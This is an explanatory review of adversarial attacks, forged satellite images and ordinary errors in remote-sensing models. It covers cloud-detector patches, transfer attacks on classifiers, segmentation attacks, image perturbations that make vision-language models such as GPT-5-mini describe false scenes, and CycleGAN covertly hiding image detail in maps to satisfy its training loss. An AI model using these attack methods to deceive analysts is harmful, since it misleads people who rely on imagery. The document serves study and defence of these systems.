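Each practical constraint weakens the attack, but the most constrained pattern still made the detector classify 63 percent of clear images as cloudy. The main results don't include a comparison with a plain white square of the same size, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from optimising the pattern.

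At 20 metres per pixel, the 100-pixel square pattern would be 2 kilometres wide on the ground and cover 4 square kilometres. If a litre of paint covers about 10 square metres, one coat would take about 400,000 litres. The paint would cover less than 4 percent of the image, but the software would give the image a label meant for those that are more than 70 percent cloud, and the user would lose all 105 square kilometres of it.

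An attacker can't easily use several smaller sites instead of one large one. A single large square made the detector report cloud in 81 percent of test images. Four squares of 50 × 50 pixels, with the same total area, did so in only 38 percent when close together and 13 percent when scattered.

Du and colleagues say they did not test the pattern outdoors because they lacked the knowledge and control of a real satellite's operation to coordinate an image with the pattern, and because an academic budget would not cover a pattern this large. They note that some solar farms and airports are much larger than 4 square kilometres, so a government could probably build it, but it could hardly do so in secret.

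The experiment was also white-box, and the team did not test whether the pattern transfers from their copy of the network to the one on the satellite. The same method did much worse against a version of the detector that reads all 13 bands. The result is good evidence that someone could fool a small cloud detector with the colours of real paints, but much weaker evidence that anyone could fool the one on Φsat-1.

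The damage also depends on the satellite making one decision for a whole image. Software that screens clouds pixel by pixel might mark only the painted square as cloudy and keep the surrounding land.

### One label for a whole scene

Patterns can be much smaller when the images are sharper. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that sorts satellite images into 63 kinds of building and land use. They had full access to the model, and placed a flat, opaque square in the middle of each image and optimised its colours until the classifier reported "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". They chose the false class in advance, so this is a creation attack in the strict sense.

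Their images came from Functional Map of the World, a collection that shows the same places on different dates, so they could test whether one patch keeps working as the light, season and viewing angle change. They used 66 sequences of at least eight images each, with little cloud, a high sun and a camera pointing nearly straight down. The table gives the share of images that received the chosen false class.

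| Patch on the ground | Computed from one image | Computed from four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 × 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 × 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% |

The rise from 19.2 to 53.1 percent may overstate how much several past images help an attacker make a durable patch. The rates appear to cover whole sequences, including the images the team used to compute the patch. One such image is 12.5 percent of an eight-image sequence and four are 50 percent, so much of the rise could come from images the attacker had already seen. In one example, a patch made the classifier call a helipad an office building but failed on the next, very similar image of the same place.

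In another example, the classifier reported a place of worship as a hospital. A map of public buildings compiled from these labels would show a hospital where the place of worship stands. The 50-metre patch made the classifier wrong on 67.3 percent of images, and about 14 percent of all images received a false class other than the intended one.

The attacks worked better where the patch covered more pixels. They often failed on large sites such as stadiums and shopping malls, because the software shrinks every image to the same size and leaves few pixels for the patch. The patches existed only in the image files, although the team used the ground sample distance to scale each one to a real-world size.

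Classifiers are even weaker against an attacker who can edit the whole image. Mei and colleagues had white-box access to a range of standard models and attacked them on AID, a set of 10,000 aerial scenes. Under the most damaging method, even the most robust models classified fewer than one image in 2,000 correctly.

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, tried to attack models without white-box access. They call an altered image "universal" if it fools many models. Each image still needs its own change, unlike with the universal perturbations that Chow and colleagues used against detectors.

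The first layers of different networks tend to respond to similar edges and textures, even if the later layers differ. Xu and Ghamisi's method relies on this similarity. They average ten images from different classes into a blurry composite, then alter the target image so that its early features in one substitute network resemble those of the composite. A second term in the loss pushes that network's prediction away from the true class.

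They computed the changes on ResNet18, a fairly small network, and showed the altered images to 15 other networks. On UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, the changes reduced those networks' accuracy from 90–98 percent to 17–41 percent. On AID, accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 6–23 percent.

The attacks transferred far better here than Chow and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found between unlike detectors. One reason may be that the task is easier, since any wrong label counts as a success. Xu and Ghamisi also trained their networks on the same half of each dataset, whereas a real attacker would rarely have the target's training images. With every wrong label, the software reports a class that is absent, but the attacker doesn't choose which one. The method could therefore spoil a land-use survey, but it would be a poor way to make software report a particular class, such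 as forest.

In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) turn Perlin noise, a standard kind of smooth, irregular texture, into fog optimised to make scene classifiers choose the wrong class. They argue that broad, soft shapes affect features that many networks share, which helps the attack transfer between them. An analyst who noticed the fog would probably blame the weather for the error. But nobody can arrange real fog in a computed pattern, so the method is plausible mainly as a way to edit image files.

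### A label for every pixel

Xu and Ghamisi also attacked land-cover segmentation, using two small sets of images. Vaihingen contains aerial images of a German town at 9 centimetres per pixel, and Zurich Summer contains satellite images at 62 centimetres per pixel. Xu and Ghamisi used a network called FCN-8s to compute changes to five test images from each set, then gave the altered images to other networks. The table gives mean F1 scores for four of these networks. Mean F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 100.

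| Model | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, attacked | Zurich, clean | Zurich, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 78.7 | 17.8 | 75.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepLab-v3+ | 84.4 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 62.6 |
| ContextNet | 81.2 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 63.7 |
| FRRNet-B | 84.3 | 28.0 | 79.3 | 67.3 |

The damage varies widely. DeepLab-v3+ lost 70 points on the aerial images but only 20 on the satellite ones, so a test on one kind of imagery doesn't reliably predict results on another. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks such as ContextNet, which use information from the whole image to label each pixel, resist the attacks better. Each set had only five test images, so this finding is tentative.

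In the attacked Vaihingen images, SegNet labelled most pixels as low vegetation, and in the Zurich images it labelled most of them as buildings. A map of Zurich made from these results would show far too much built-up land and too little of most other classes, such as trees and water. A map of Vaihingen would show many roofs and roads as grass. The attack creates one class on a large scale and hides the others, but Xu and Ghamisi did not choose which class would dominate.

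Such a map would look wrong to anyone who knew the town. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, note a similar problem with attacks on street scenes, which often damage the output so much that they are easy to spot. They designed three attacks that are harder to notice because they change chosen labels and preserve the rest. One makes objects disappear into their surroundings, another moves them, and the third, a creation attack, embeds fake labels. They report relatively high success rates on three collections of street images.

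*Stealthy Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing* (2024), by Bai, Cao and colleagues, applies this idea to overhead images. Their attack changes one class on the map and leaves the others nearly unchanged. In *GeoThreat* (2026), Fu, Bai and colleagues describe it as targeting specific victim classes and using a mask to constrain the changes. The attack mainly hides the chosen class, but because every pixel needs a label, it also produces false areas of whatever class replaces it.

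A selective attack would be more useful to a deceiver than a destructive one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a district of 100 square kilometres has 60 of forest and 40 of other land, including 2 where loggers have just cut the trees. The software maps everything correctly until an attacker makes it label those 2 square kilometres as forest. The map still labels 98 percent of the district correctly. Its precision for forest is 97 percent and its recall 100 percent, which most users would consider excellent, but it shows none of the new logging. If the attacker made the software label the same area as water instead, the map would show a flood or a reservoir that doesn't exist.

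### Models trained for many tasks

Many newer systems adapt a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a broad collection of images before being trained for a particular map. These models can make errors even without an attacker. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 12 ordinary kinds of image damage, including cloud, haze, blur and missing data, at five levels of severity. Artificial cloud cut one model's segmentation score, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, from 59.5 to 37.4. The score of another model, ScaleMAE, fell only from 68.9 to 65.4.

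The type of training made a large difference to scene classification. SatMAE++, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, fell from 91.4 percent accuracy to an average of 67.5 percent on damaged images. The larger version of GeoRSCLIP, which learned by matching images with text, fell only from 97.4 to 91.8 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches a model to rely less on fine local detail. But deliberate attacks on models that combine images and text have been quite successful.

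Fu and colleagues attacked seven vision-language models, two of them specialised for overhead images. They take an image of one type of land cover, choose a second image that shows another, and alter the first until a model describes it like the second. They do this without access to the models under attack. Instead they use five versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, some for the whole picture and some for small parts of it. Writing z for the list that describes the whole picture, x for the original image, δ for the change and t for the target image, the attack minimises

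1 − cos(z(x + δ), z(t)) + 0.5 × (mismatch between parts)

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. No pixel value may change by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, twice the limit that Chow and colleagues used. The second term matches the most influential parts of the altered image with similar parts of the target. Without it, success against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 50.0 to 42.2 percent.

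The team made 500 pairs of images from UCM and SIRI-WHU, another set of overhead scenes. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target images above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. No pair scored above 0.5 without an attack.

| Model under attack | UCM image altered to resemble SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU image altered to resemble UCM |
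|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (general) | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat (overhead images) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (overhead images) | 70.8% | 72.6% |

In one example, models described a residential area as parking lots and cars. This creation attack lets the attacker choose the false result, and it works without access to the models' parameters. An older method, AttackVLM, used the same five encoders and reached only 8.8 percent against GPT-5-mini in the first setting, so transfer has improved quickly.

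The result for GPT-5-mini is more informative than GeoChat's higher results because GeoChat's image encoder is a version of CLIP. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and current models may respond differently. A similarity of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard. GPT-5-mini's average in the first setting was 0.50, so many of its descriptions were probably only partly about the false scene.

In a separate test with AID, Fu and colleagues asked the models to choose a class from a list, and GeoChat and TeoChat, which are specialised for overhead images, were more vulnerable than the general models. An organisation that asks one of these models which of its images show new buildings or flooded land could get a fluent description of something that isn't there. The attack they tested requires altering the image file, and they did not test whether a pattern on the ground could have the same effect.

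## The view that forged images are the greater danger

When an attacker alters a file so that a model describes houses as a car park, the picture still shows houses, and an analyst who opens it will see the mistake. Some people therefore think forgery is the greater danger. An attacker who can change the file can instead paint in an airliner, which the detector will report and the analyst will see.

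A forger doesn't need the model's parameters, or even to know which model the target runs. Transfer between models was the weakest part of the case for engineered patterns, but a convincing picture of an aircraft should work on any competent detector. Improving the detector doesn't help, because a detector that is better at finding real aircraft will also report more of the convincing forgeries.

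A forger can use the same tools to add objects to an image or to hide real ones, for example by painting bare concrete over an aircraft. However, someone has to accept the file as a genuine image, and most of the disagreement about this view is over how hard that is to achieve.

People faked satellite images before generative models made it easy. The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) mentions a supposed fire in New York's Central Park and an image of India lit up on the night of Diwali. In *Deep fake geography*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) cite an official who warned that people were already using AI to manipulate satellite images for malicious purposes. The official was at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images for the Department of Defense. Zhao's team could not safely obtain any of the manipulated images to study,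 so they made their own.

### Turning a map into a satellite image

They used CycleGAN, a model that learns to translate between two kinds of image, in this case street maps and satellite images. It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

CycleGAN trains two generators at once. G turns a map m into a photograph, and F turns a photograph p into a map. Each has its own discriminator. If D(p) is the probability that the photograph p is real, the contest over photographs concerns the average value of

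log D(p) + log(1 − D(G(m)))

The discriminator's parameters change to raise this number, and the generator's to lower it. With this term alone, G could ignore the map, because a convincing picture of any neighbourhood would pass. CycleGAN therefore also minimises a cycle loss:

‖F(G(m)) − m‖ + ‖G(F(p)) − p‖

The first part penalises G unless F can recover the original map from the generated photograph, which pushes G to put streets and buildings where the map shows them. Training needs only a collection of maps and a collection of photographs, which do not have to be paired.

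Zhao and colleagues created their forgeries by applying the look of one city to the map of another. They used a map of Tacoma, in the US state of Washington, and the look of nearby Seattle and of Beijing. In the University of Washington's published examples, the Seattle version of a Tacoma neighbourhood has low-rise buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version has taller buildings that cast shadows. The roads and the positions of the buildings are similar in both. An untrained viewer might blame the odd colours and shadows on poor image quality.

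These forgeries replace the real landscape with an invented one, but they are a fairly weak example of inventing objects, because a building detector would probably report most buildings where real ones stand. The errors would mainly be in the buildings' height, the vegetation and the type of district, so they would affect a land-cover map more than a count of buildings. A forger could invent a building by first drawing it on the base map, but Zhao and colleagues used Tacoma's real layout. Street maps also leave out aircraft, vehicles and ships, so this method can't put an airliner on a chosen parking stand. The team made the images to study how to recognise forgeries, and we can't tell from their results how object detectors respond to them.

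### The photograph hidden in the map

CycleGAN can also meet its training goal in a way nobody intended. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then used it to turn a new photograph into a map and back. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The dots were not visible on the map, where the roof was plain grey, but they reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

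This happens because the cycle loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction. An ordinary map does not show dots on a roof, the colour of a house or the position of each tree, so F learned to encode these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and G learned to decode it. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, the pattern became visible in parts of the map that had looked blank. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the result as a full-resolution blueprint of the photograph, hidden inside a map that looks normal.

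The hidden pattern is fragile. JPEG compression destroyed it, and random noise with a typical size of 3 out of 256 brightness levels damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as much stronger noise did. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, did little harm.

The pattern also encodes specific objects. Chu and colleagues added a tree to a grass field at two spots and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

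This matters for forgery partly because the near-perfect reconstructions make the model appear to have more information than it does. A map drawn by a person contains no hidden pattern, so the fine detail G adds to a forged image of Tacoma, such as roofs and trees, is a guess based on other places.

It also gives an attacker a way to control the generator. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph p\*, started from an unrelated map and adjusted the map step by step to minimise

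‖G(m) − p\*‖

The altered map looked the same as the original, but the generator G turned it into the chosen photograph. Almost any starting map worked. This is a creation attack on the model that makes the image, and it would succeed as long as the software that later analyzes the image works correctly. The attack needs white-box access because each step depends on the generator's parameters. The required change to the map became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the cycle loss itself makes the generator easier to attack.

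An organisation would be exposed to the attack if it generated images from maps that other people supply. The University of Washington suggests that generated images could legitimately fill gaps for periods with no satellite image, if they are clearly labelled as simulations. Saving every incoming map as a JPEG would probably defeat the attack. Chu and colleagues propose adding a channel to the map to hold the missing details, so that the model is less likely to hide them.

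### Adding an object with a sentence

Text-guided editing doesn't depend on what a map shows. The user picks a place in an image and types what should be there. Many editors of this kind use diffusion. During training, the software mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

With a = 0.81, the mixture contains 0.9 times the image and about 0.44 times the noise. As a approaches zero, the image disappears. A network receives the mixture and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step. The caption steers the estimate towards a particular subject, such as an airliner seen from above.

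To change only part of an existing image, the software can restore the original pixels outside the chosen area after every step, adding a matching amount of noise to them. The network then has to fill the gap with something that suits both the caption and the surroundings. If nearby hangars cast shadows to the north, an airliner fits better if its shadow also points north. Other editing programs give the network the whole original as an extra input and redraw everything, which can alter details that the user never mentioned.

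A forged image has to look likely, but it may still be physically wrong. A general image editor may have no information about the ground sample distance, so it can draw objects at the wrong size. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an airliner drawn 300 pixels long would measure 90 metres, longer than any in service. General editors also produce ordinary colour pictures, while Sentinel-2 records 13 bands. A forged fire can look convincing in colour but lack the short-wave infrared signal that Foulon and colleagues' fire model uses. To make that model report a fire, someone would have to forge the invisible bands as well.

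### Generated images that software misreads

Generative models can produce bands outside the visible range. Burnel, Fatras and Courty (2020), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Hyperspectral examples with a modified Wasserstein GAN*, used an image of Houston that records 48 narrow bands for every square metre of ground. A classifier identifies the material in each pixel from its spectrum, which is its brightness in all the bands. The team wanted to generate spectra that look like one material but that the classifier labels as another.

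Their method is black-box, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They gave each real spectrum a weight that rises with the classifier's error on it:

weight ∝ e^(w × error)

If the error is 1 minus the score for the correct class, and w is 5, a spectrum that the classifier scores at 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one that it scores at 0.9. A GAN trained on the weighted collection learns to produce more of the kind of spectra that the classifier already gets wrong.

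| Material | Real spectra misclassified | Generated spectra misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy grass | 18% | 66% |
| Cars | 61% | 81% |
| Crosswalks | 95% | 99% |

Only the grass result is impressive, since the classifier already failed on most real cars and nearly all real crosswalks. It labelled the generated grass mainly as evergreen trees and stressed grass, although the spectra were on average closer to healthy grass than to either. A map made from these spectra would show stressed vegetation in place of healthy grass, but the method doesn't let the attacker choose the false class. The classifier was also easy to fool, since its accuracy was only 52 percent over all materials. The team generated only single spectra, while a believable image needs thousands of neighbouring pixels that are consistent with one another.

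In a follow-up, *Generating natural adversarial Remote Sensing Images* (2021), Burnel, Fatras and colleagues applied the method to pictures. They used aerial images of Potsdam, Germany, with 5-centimetre pixels, and a YOLOv3 detector that was 99.5 percent accurate on real images. They trained an ordinary GAN to generate small pictures of cars, then adapted it to favour cars that the detector would miss. The detector missed 2.6 percent of the ordinary generated cars and 7.8 percent of the adapted ones.

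The team was testing a hiding attack, and these numbers make it look weak. But they also roughly measure how often a forged image would fool the detector. The detector reported a car in about 97 percent of the pictures generated by the ordinary GAN, and none of those cars existed. A forger would not need a special method to fool the software, since the ordinary GAN's pictures led to false car reports more often than those from the GAN trained to evade the detector.

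The test was an easy one for generated cars to pass. Each picture was a close crop of a car, and the team did not check where the detector drew its box. A forger usually has to insert a car into a larger scene, where the edges and lighting could reveal the forgery or confuse the detector. At 5 centimetres per pixel, a car is also about six times as many pixels long as in the sharpest commercial satellite images. A blurry 15-pixel car would be easier to fake because it has less detail to get wrong, but the detector would also detect real ones with less confidence. The result supports the claim that detectors report generated objects, but it does not show how often they would report an airliner that a text-guided editor adds to a satellite image.

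Burnel, Fatras and colleagues also altered real pictures so that software would miss the cars in them, which is another hiding attack. A generator redrew a square in the middle of each picture, in visible and infrared light. A segmentation model's accuracy on the Potsdam cars fell from 76 to 48 percent. The accuracy of 74 people who were shown pictures fell only from 92 to 84 percent, so most people could still see the cars that the software missed. The same people reported a car in about 5 percent of the pictures without one, though each saw only two such pictures.

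As with a perturbation, an analyst who looks at these images will often disagree with the software. Zhuang and colleagues report that their computed fog can push a classifier towards a chosen false class, but an analyst who can see the ground through the fog may still notice that the label is wrong. A well-forged object deceives the analyst as well as the software.

### An altered base and a one-click tool

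By 2026, forged satellite images were appearing in the news as well as in research. In March of that year, the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times published an altered satellite image of a US base. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes fakes that appeared in Iranian media early in the US and Israeli war with Iran. They showed damage to a US base in Bahrain, and their makers seem to have used Google's AI to add the damage to Google Earth images.

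Genuine satellite images later showed that the base had suffered damage, but not the damage shown in the fake. Given the fake image, a model that labels the whole site as damaged or undamaged would have been right by accident, while a model that outlines each damaged building would have reported destruction that never happened and could have missed some of the real damage.

On 30 July, Google made this kind of editing much simpler by adding a "create image" feature to the web version of Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 produced a picture based on the existing imagery. The nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that Google suggested harmless uses, such as drawing up property plans or showing Pompeii before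 the eruption. A "refine" button could make an unconvincing scene more realistic.

Researchers tried less harmless requests within hours. Henk van Ess, who investigates using public sources, told NPR that the tool had refused none of a series of requests, including ones for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. NPR's journalists made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Korda put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and asked readers to tell them apart.

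GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, said people were already using the tool to create fake military positions and relabel buildings as schools, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Rolls Back AI Feature That Generated Fake Satellite Images In Seconds* (2026). Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after the launch, and said it would work on stronger safeguards.

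Withdrawing the feature didn't remove the ability to forge satellite images, since the fakes of the base in Bahrain came before it. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the tool streamlined something people could already do, and he expected this to make fakes more common. Forging satellite images has still become much easier since 2021, when Zhao and colleagues had to train their own model to do it, whereas a Google Earth user in July 2026 only had to write a sentence.

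Google said in its defence that every image carried an invisible watermark and that, as NDTV Profit's *AI Image Generation Feature Pulled From Google Earth After Fake Images Surface* (2026) reports, the generated images were never visible to other people in the main Google Earth. The watermark helps only if someone checks it, and Korda doubts that a casual viewer would. The second point is more relevant to automated analysis, because the tool gave each user a picture without changing the imagery that everyone else relies on.

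### Who is likely to be deceived

Korda is sharply critical of Google but doesn't think such images are likely to start wars or influence military targeting by themselves. He worries that they can cause panic and confusion and quickly sway public opinion. They may also damage trust in genuine images. In his example, a military accused of bombing a school could answer with a forged image that shows suspicious tunnels underneath. Even if the forgery doesn't convince everyone, it may make people unsure which image is real, and a correct detection then loses much of its value as evidence.

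An intelligence agency would probably be harder to fool than the public. Companies and institutions usually control satellite images from the camera to the customer, which is why Godin thinks the images have been a fairly safe way to verify events. A Google Earth screenshot can't replace the file that a satellite operator delivers, which includes the full set of bands, the camera geometry and the map coordinates.

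The forger must also add the object to later images if it is supposed to be permanent. Sentinel-2 passes over the same place about every five days, so an invented building would have to appear in roughly 73 images a year, apart from cloudy ones, with the right shadows and season each time. A single image from another operator could expose the forgery. A temporary object is much easier to fake. An aircraft may be on an apron on Monday and gone on Tuesday, so its absence from the next image doesn't show that the first was forged. Every passing satellite photographs a pattern on the ground without further work by the attacker, but an analyst can see that the pattern isn't an aircraft.

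These objections are strong for a military system that receives images directly from its own satellites, but weaker for newsrooms, aid organisations and volunteer investigators who take images from social media. These users might also ask a vision-language model what a picture shows. If the model describes a forged crater, they may take its answer as independent confirmation.

None of these accounts of the fake base or the Google Earth feature describes a forged image entering an automated pipeline. The fakes they describe circulated in the media and among people online, so the danger to the public rests on actual cases. The lack of a reported case in an automated system is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an agency that had accepted a forgery might not know, or might not announce it. But without such a case, the danger to automated systems is still an inference from the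 facts that people can now forge overhead images easily and that at least one detector readily reported generated cars.

Forged images may be easier to insert into training data than into the live supply of images. A forged scene labelled as genuine could enter a public collection without anyone breaking into a satellite operator's systems. One forged airfield among hundreds of thousands of images would probably have little effect on the model. To create a backdoor, a forger would need many forged images with a consistent trigger, and generative tools would make them easier to produce.

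## The view that ordinary error matters more than attack

Detectors report nonexistent objects every day without being attacked, whereas forging an image or computing an adversarial pattern takes some work. Some people therefore think ordinary errors deserve more attention than attacks. They argue that these errors already account for most false detections, and that an attacker can usually get the same result more easily by other means.

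The second claim is hard to test directly because nobody counts false detections by cause, but it is probably right. Any detector with a precision below 100 percent reports false objects in normal use, while nearly all the attacks on overhead images described in research are experiments.

### Why an attacker might not bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the first argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defending models against small input changes followed much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model then makes a mistake. Many of these papers present this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a real attacker with the same goal would choose to follow these rules.

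Stop signs are the usual example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern, stick it on the sign and hope it works on the cars' models. They could also knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing ones anyway.

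Knocking over a sign is a hiding attack. The paper's closest case to a creation attack is a guarded checkpoint, where an intruder wants a face-recognition system to report an authorised person who isn't there. Other researchers had tried this with specially made glasses. Gilmer and colleagues think a real intruder would prefer a good disguise, because it also fools the guard. By the same reasoning, a forged airliner would be a better choice than an adversarial patch wherever an analyst looks at the image.

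Human checks can also make an attack backfire. A driver could alter a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it, but the error would ensure that a person reviews the photograph. On the ship-monitoring service Skylight, users see the image around each reported vessel, so a false ship could lead them to notice the patch that created it.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker's changes would have to be invisible, and found no convincing example. This weakens the case for studying the faint perturbations used in much of the research on creation attacks. An analyst rarely has an unaltered copy of the image to compare, so an attacker who can edit the file only has to keep it from looking suspicious, and only if someone will look at it.

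They also propose a check on defences, the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that increases ordinary error makes this attack more likely to succeed. For example, the constrained detector that Lébé and colleagues built resisted attacks better but did worse on everyday photographs with no attacker present, which makes it a poor choice for a user who rarely faces attacks.

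Ordinary and engineered errors may also be closely related. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof, for one artificial dataset, that a model with even a small rate of ordinary error is sensitive to small changes in typical inputs. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one random input in 100 million. The proof doesn't cover real images, but it suggests that reducing ordinary error may be one of the better defences against attack.

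The 2018 paper is about machine learning in general, so applying it to overhead images extends its argument. The evidence that ordinary false detections are common comes from the errors themselves, not from the paper.

### Lookalikes on land and at sea

Google's Open Buildings and Microsoft's building footprints each contain more than a billion outlines that software drew from overhead images. Rocks, bare soil and clumps of vegetation can look like roofs, especially in dry regions where people build with local earth and stone. Google gives each outline a confidence score, so users can decide how many false buildings to accept. Microsoft estimated from 1,000 randomly chosen outlines in its US dataset that no more than about 1 percent were false. At that rate, a billion outlines would include up to about 10 million false buildings.

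An error rate measured in one country may not hold in another. A detector learns what empty ground looks like from its training images, and unfamiliar soil, snow or vegetation can raise its scores slightly across the whole image. A slight rise is enough to cause many more false detections, because the threshold is far out in the tail of the background scores.

Suppose a scene has five million candidate boxes on empty ground, and their logits follow a bell curve with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With a score threshold of 0.4, the software reports about 480 false boxes. If unfamiliar terrain raises every logit by 1, it reports about 5,500, roughly eleven times as many, even though the average score on empty ground rises only slightly and stays below 0.02.

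Weather can also cause detection errors. Mei and colleagues ranked detectors by their performance on aerial images with artificial fog, rain and snow. YOLOv5 came first and YOLOv3 second in all three, as they did on clean images. The team also tested four kinds of adversarial patch, all meant to hide objects. A different detector came first against each patch, and YOLOv5 was outside the top five for two of them. A detector that copes well with bad weather may therefore still be weak against an attack. The rankings combine missed and false objects, so they don't show how many false detections the weather caused.

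At sea, radar can add objects to the image itself. A radar satellite sends out regular pulses and works out where an object lies along its flight path from the changing frequency of the echo. Because the pulses sample this frequency only f times a second, the software can't distinguish two frequencies that differ by exactly f. It therefore puts some of the echo from a bright object in the wrong place, at a distance of

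Δx = λ × R × f / (2v)

where λ is the radar's wavelength, R its distance from the object and v the satellite's speed. For Sentinel-1, λ is about 5.5 centimetres, R about 850 kilometres, f about 1,700 and v about 7.5 kilometres per second, which gives roughly 5 kilometres. A large ship or a steel tower on the coast can therefore produce faint copies of itself on empty water several kilometres away. An analyst sees the ghost too, so a better detector alone won't necessarily solve the problem. Real rocks and oil platforms add to the confusion.

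Land-cover maps have higher error rates than building datasets, partly because many classes have no clear boundary between them. ESA's global WorldCover map for 2021, at 10 metres per pixel, has an overall accuracy of about 77 percent. Grassland, shrubs and crops are especially easy to confuse.

Comparing two such maps can produce false changes. Suppose two yearly maps are each 77 percent accurate and their errors are independent. On land that hasn't changed, both are right for only 0.77², or 59 percent, of the pixels. Most of the remaining 41 percent could appear as new fields, lost forest or other changes that never happened. In practice the maps would probably share some errors, which would mean fewer false changes but would leave some land misclassified in both years.

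### Detail that the sensor never recorded

Super-resolution software sharpens a coarse image by adding detail that the sensor did not record. The sharper image is synthetic, although nobody intends it as a forgery. Sentinel-2 images are a popular subject because they are free and frequent but too coarse to show most individual houses, with 10-metre pixels in even the best bands.

Donike, Aybar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion* that many sharp images are consistent with the same coarse one. Simple arithmetic shows why. A 10-metre pixel covers the same ground as sixteen 2.5-metre pixels, and the sensor records roughly their average:

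y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

The value of one large pixel is the average of the 16 small pixels inside it, which gives one equation with 16 unknowns. Suppose dark soil reflects 10 percent of the light and a roof 5 metres square reflects 50 percent. The roof fills four of the small pixels, so the average is (4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.1) / 16, or 0.2. A bare field that reflects 20 percent everywhere gives the same value. Even if there is a roof, it could be in any of nine positions on the grid.

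Neighbouring pixels help, since a road or a row of houses makes some arrangements more likely than others. But much of the information is still missing. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a model that takes in 128 × 128 pixels in four bands, or 65,536 numbers, and outputs 1,048,576. It has to fill in the rest from patterns it learned in training.

One check is to shrink the sharp image back to 10-metre resolution and compare it with the original. This catches changes in overall brightness or colour, but it misses an invented roof if the sharp pixels average out to the original values.

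A better test needs a real sharp image of the same place. Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024) paired Sentinel-2 images with sharper ones from aircraft and other satellites in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*. They used only pairs from the same day and removed any with clouds, poor alignment or visible defects. The project page, ESAOpenSR's *opensr-test*, defines three outcomes:

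- A hallucination is detail in the super-resolved image that is absent from the real sharp image.
- An omission is detail in the real sharp image that is absent from the super-resolved one.
- An improvement is detail in both of them that is absent from the coarse image.

To apply these definitions, the software first enlarges the coarse image to the same size as the other two. It then measures how far the super-resolved image is from the coarse image and from the real sharp one, and divides both distances by the distance between the coarse and the sharp image. If the results are a (distance from coarse) and b (distance from sharp), the scores are

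omission = a + b × (1 − e^(−0.8(a + b − 1)))

improvement = b + a × (1 − e^(−0.8(a + b − 1)))

hallucination = e^(−0.4ab)

and the lowest score decides the label. Three invented cases show how this works.

| Distance from coarse image (a) | Distance from sharp image (b) | Omission score | Improvement score | Hallucination score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Omission |
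| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.93 | Improvement |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 0.20 | Hallucination |

In the first case the model has added almost nothing, in the second it has added nearly the right detail, and in the third its output resembles neither image. Aybar and colleagues chose the constants 0.8 and 0.4 to match the judgement of three experts, so the borders between the labels are partly subjective.

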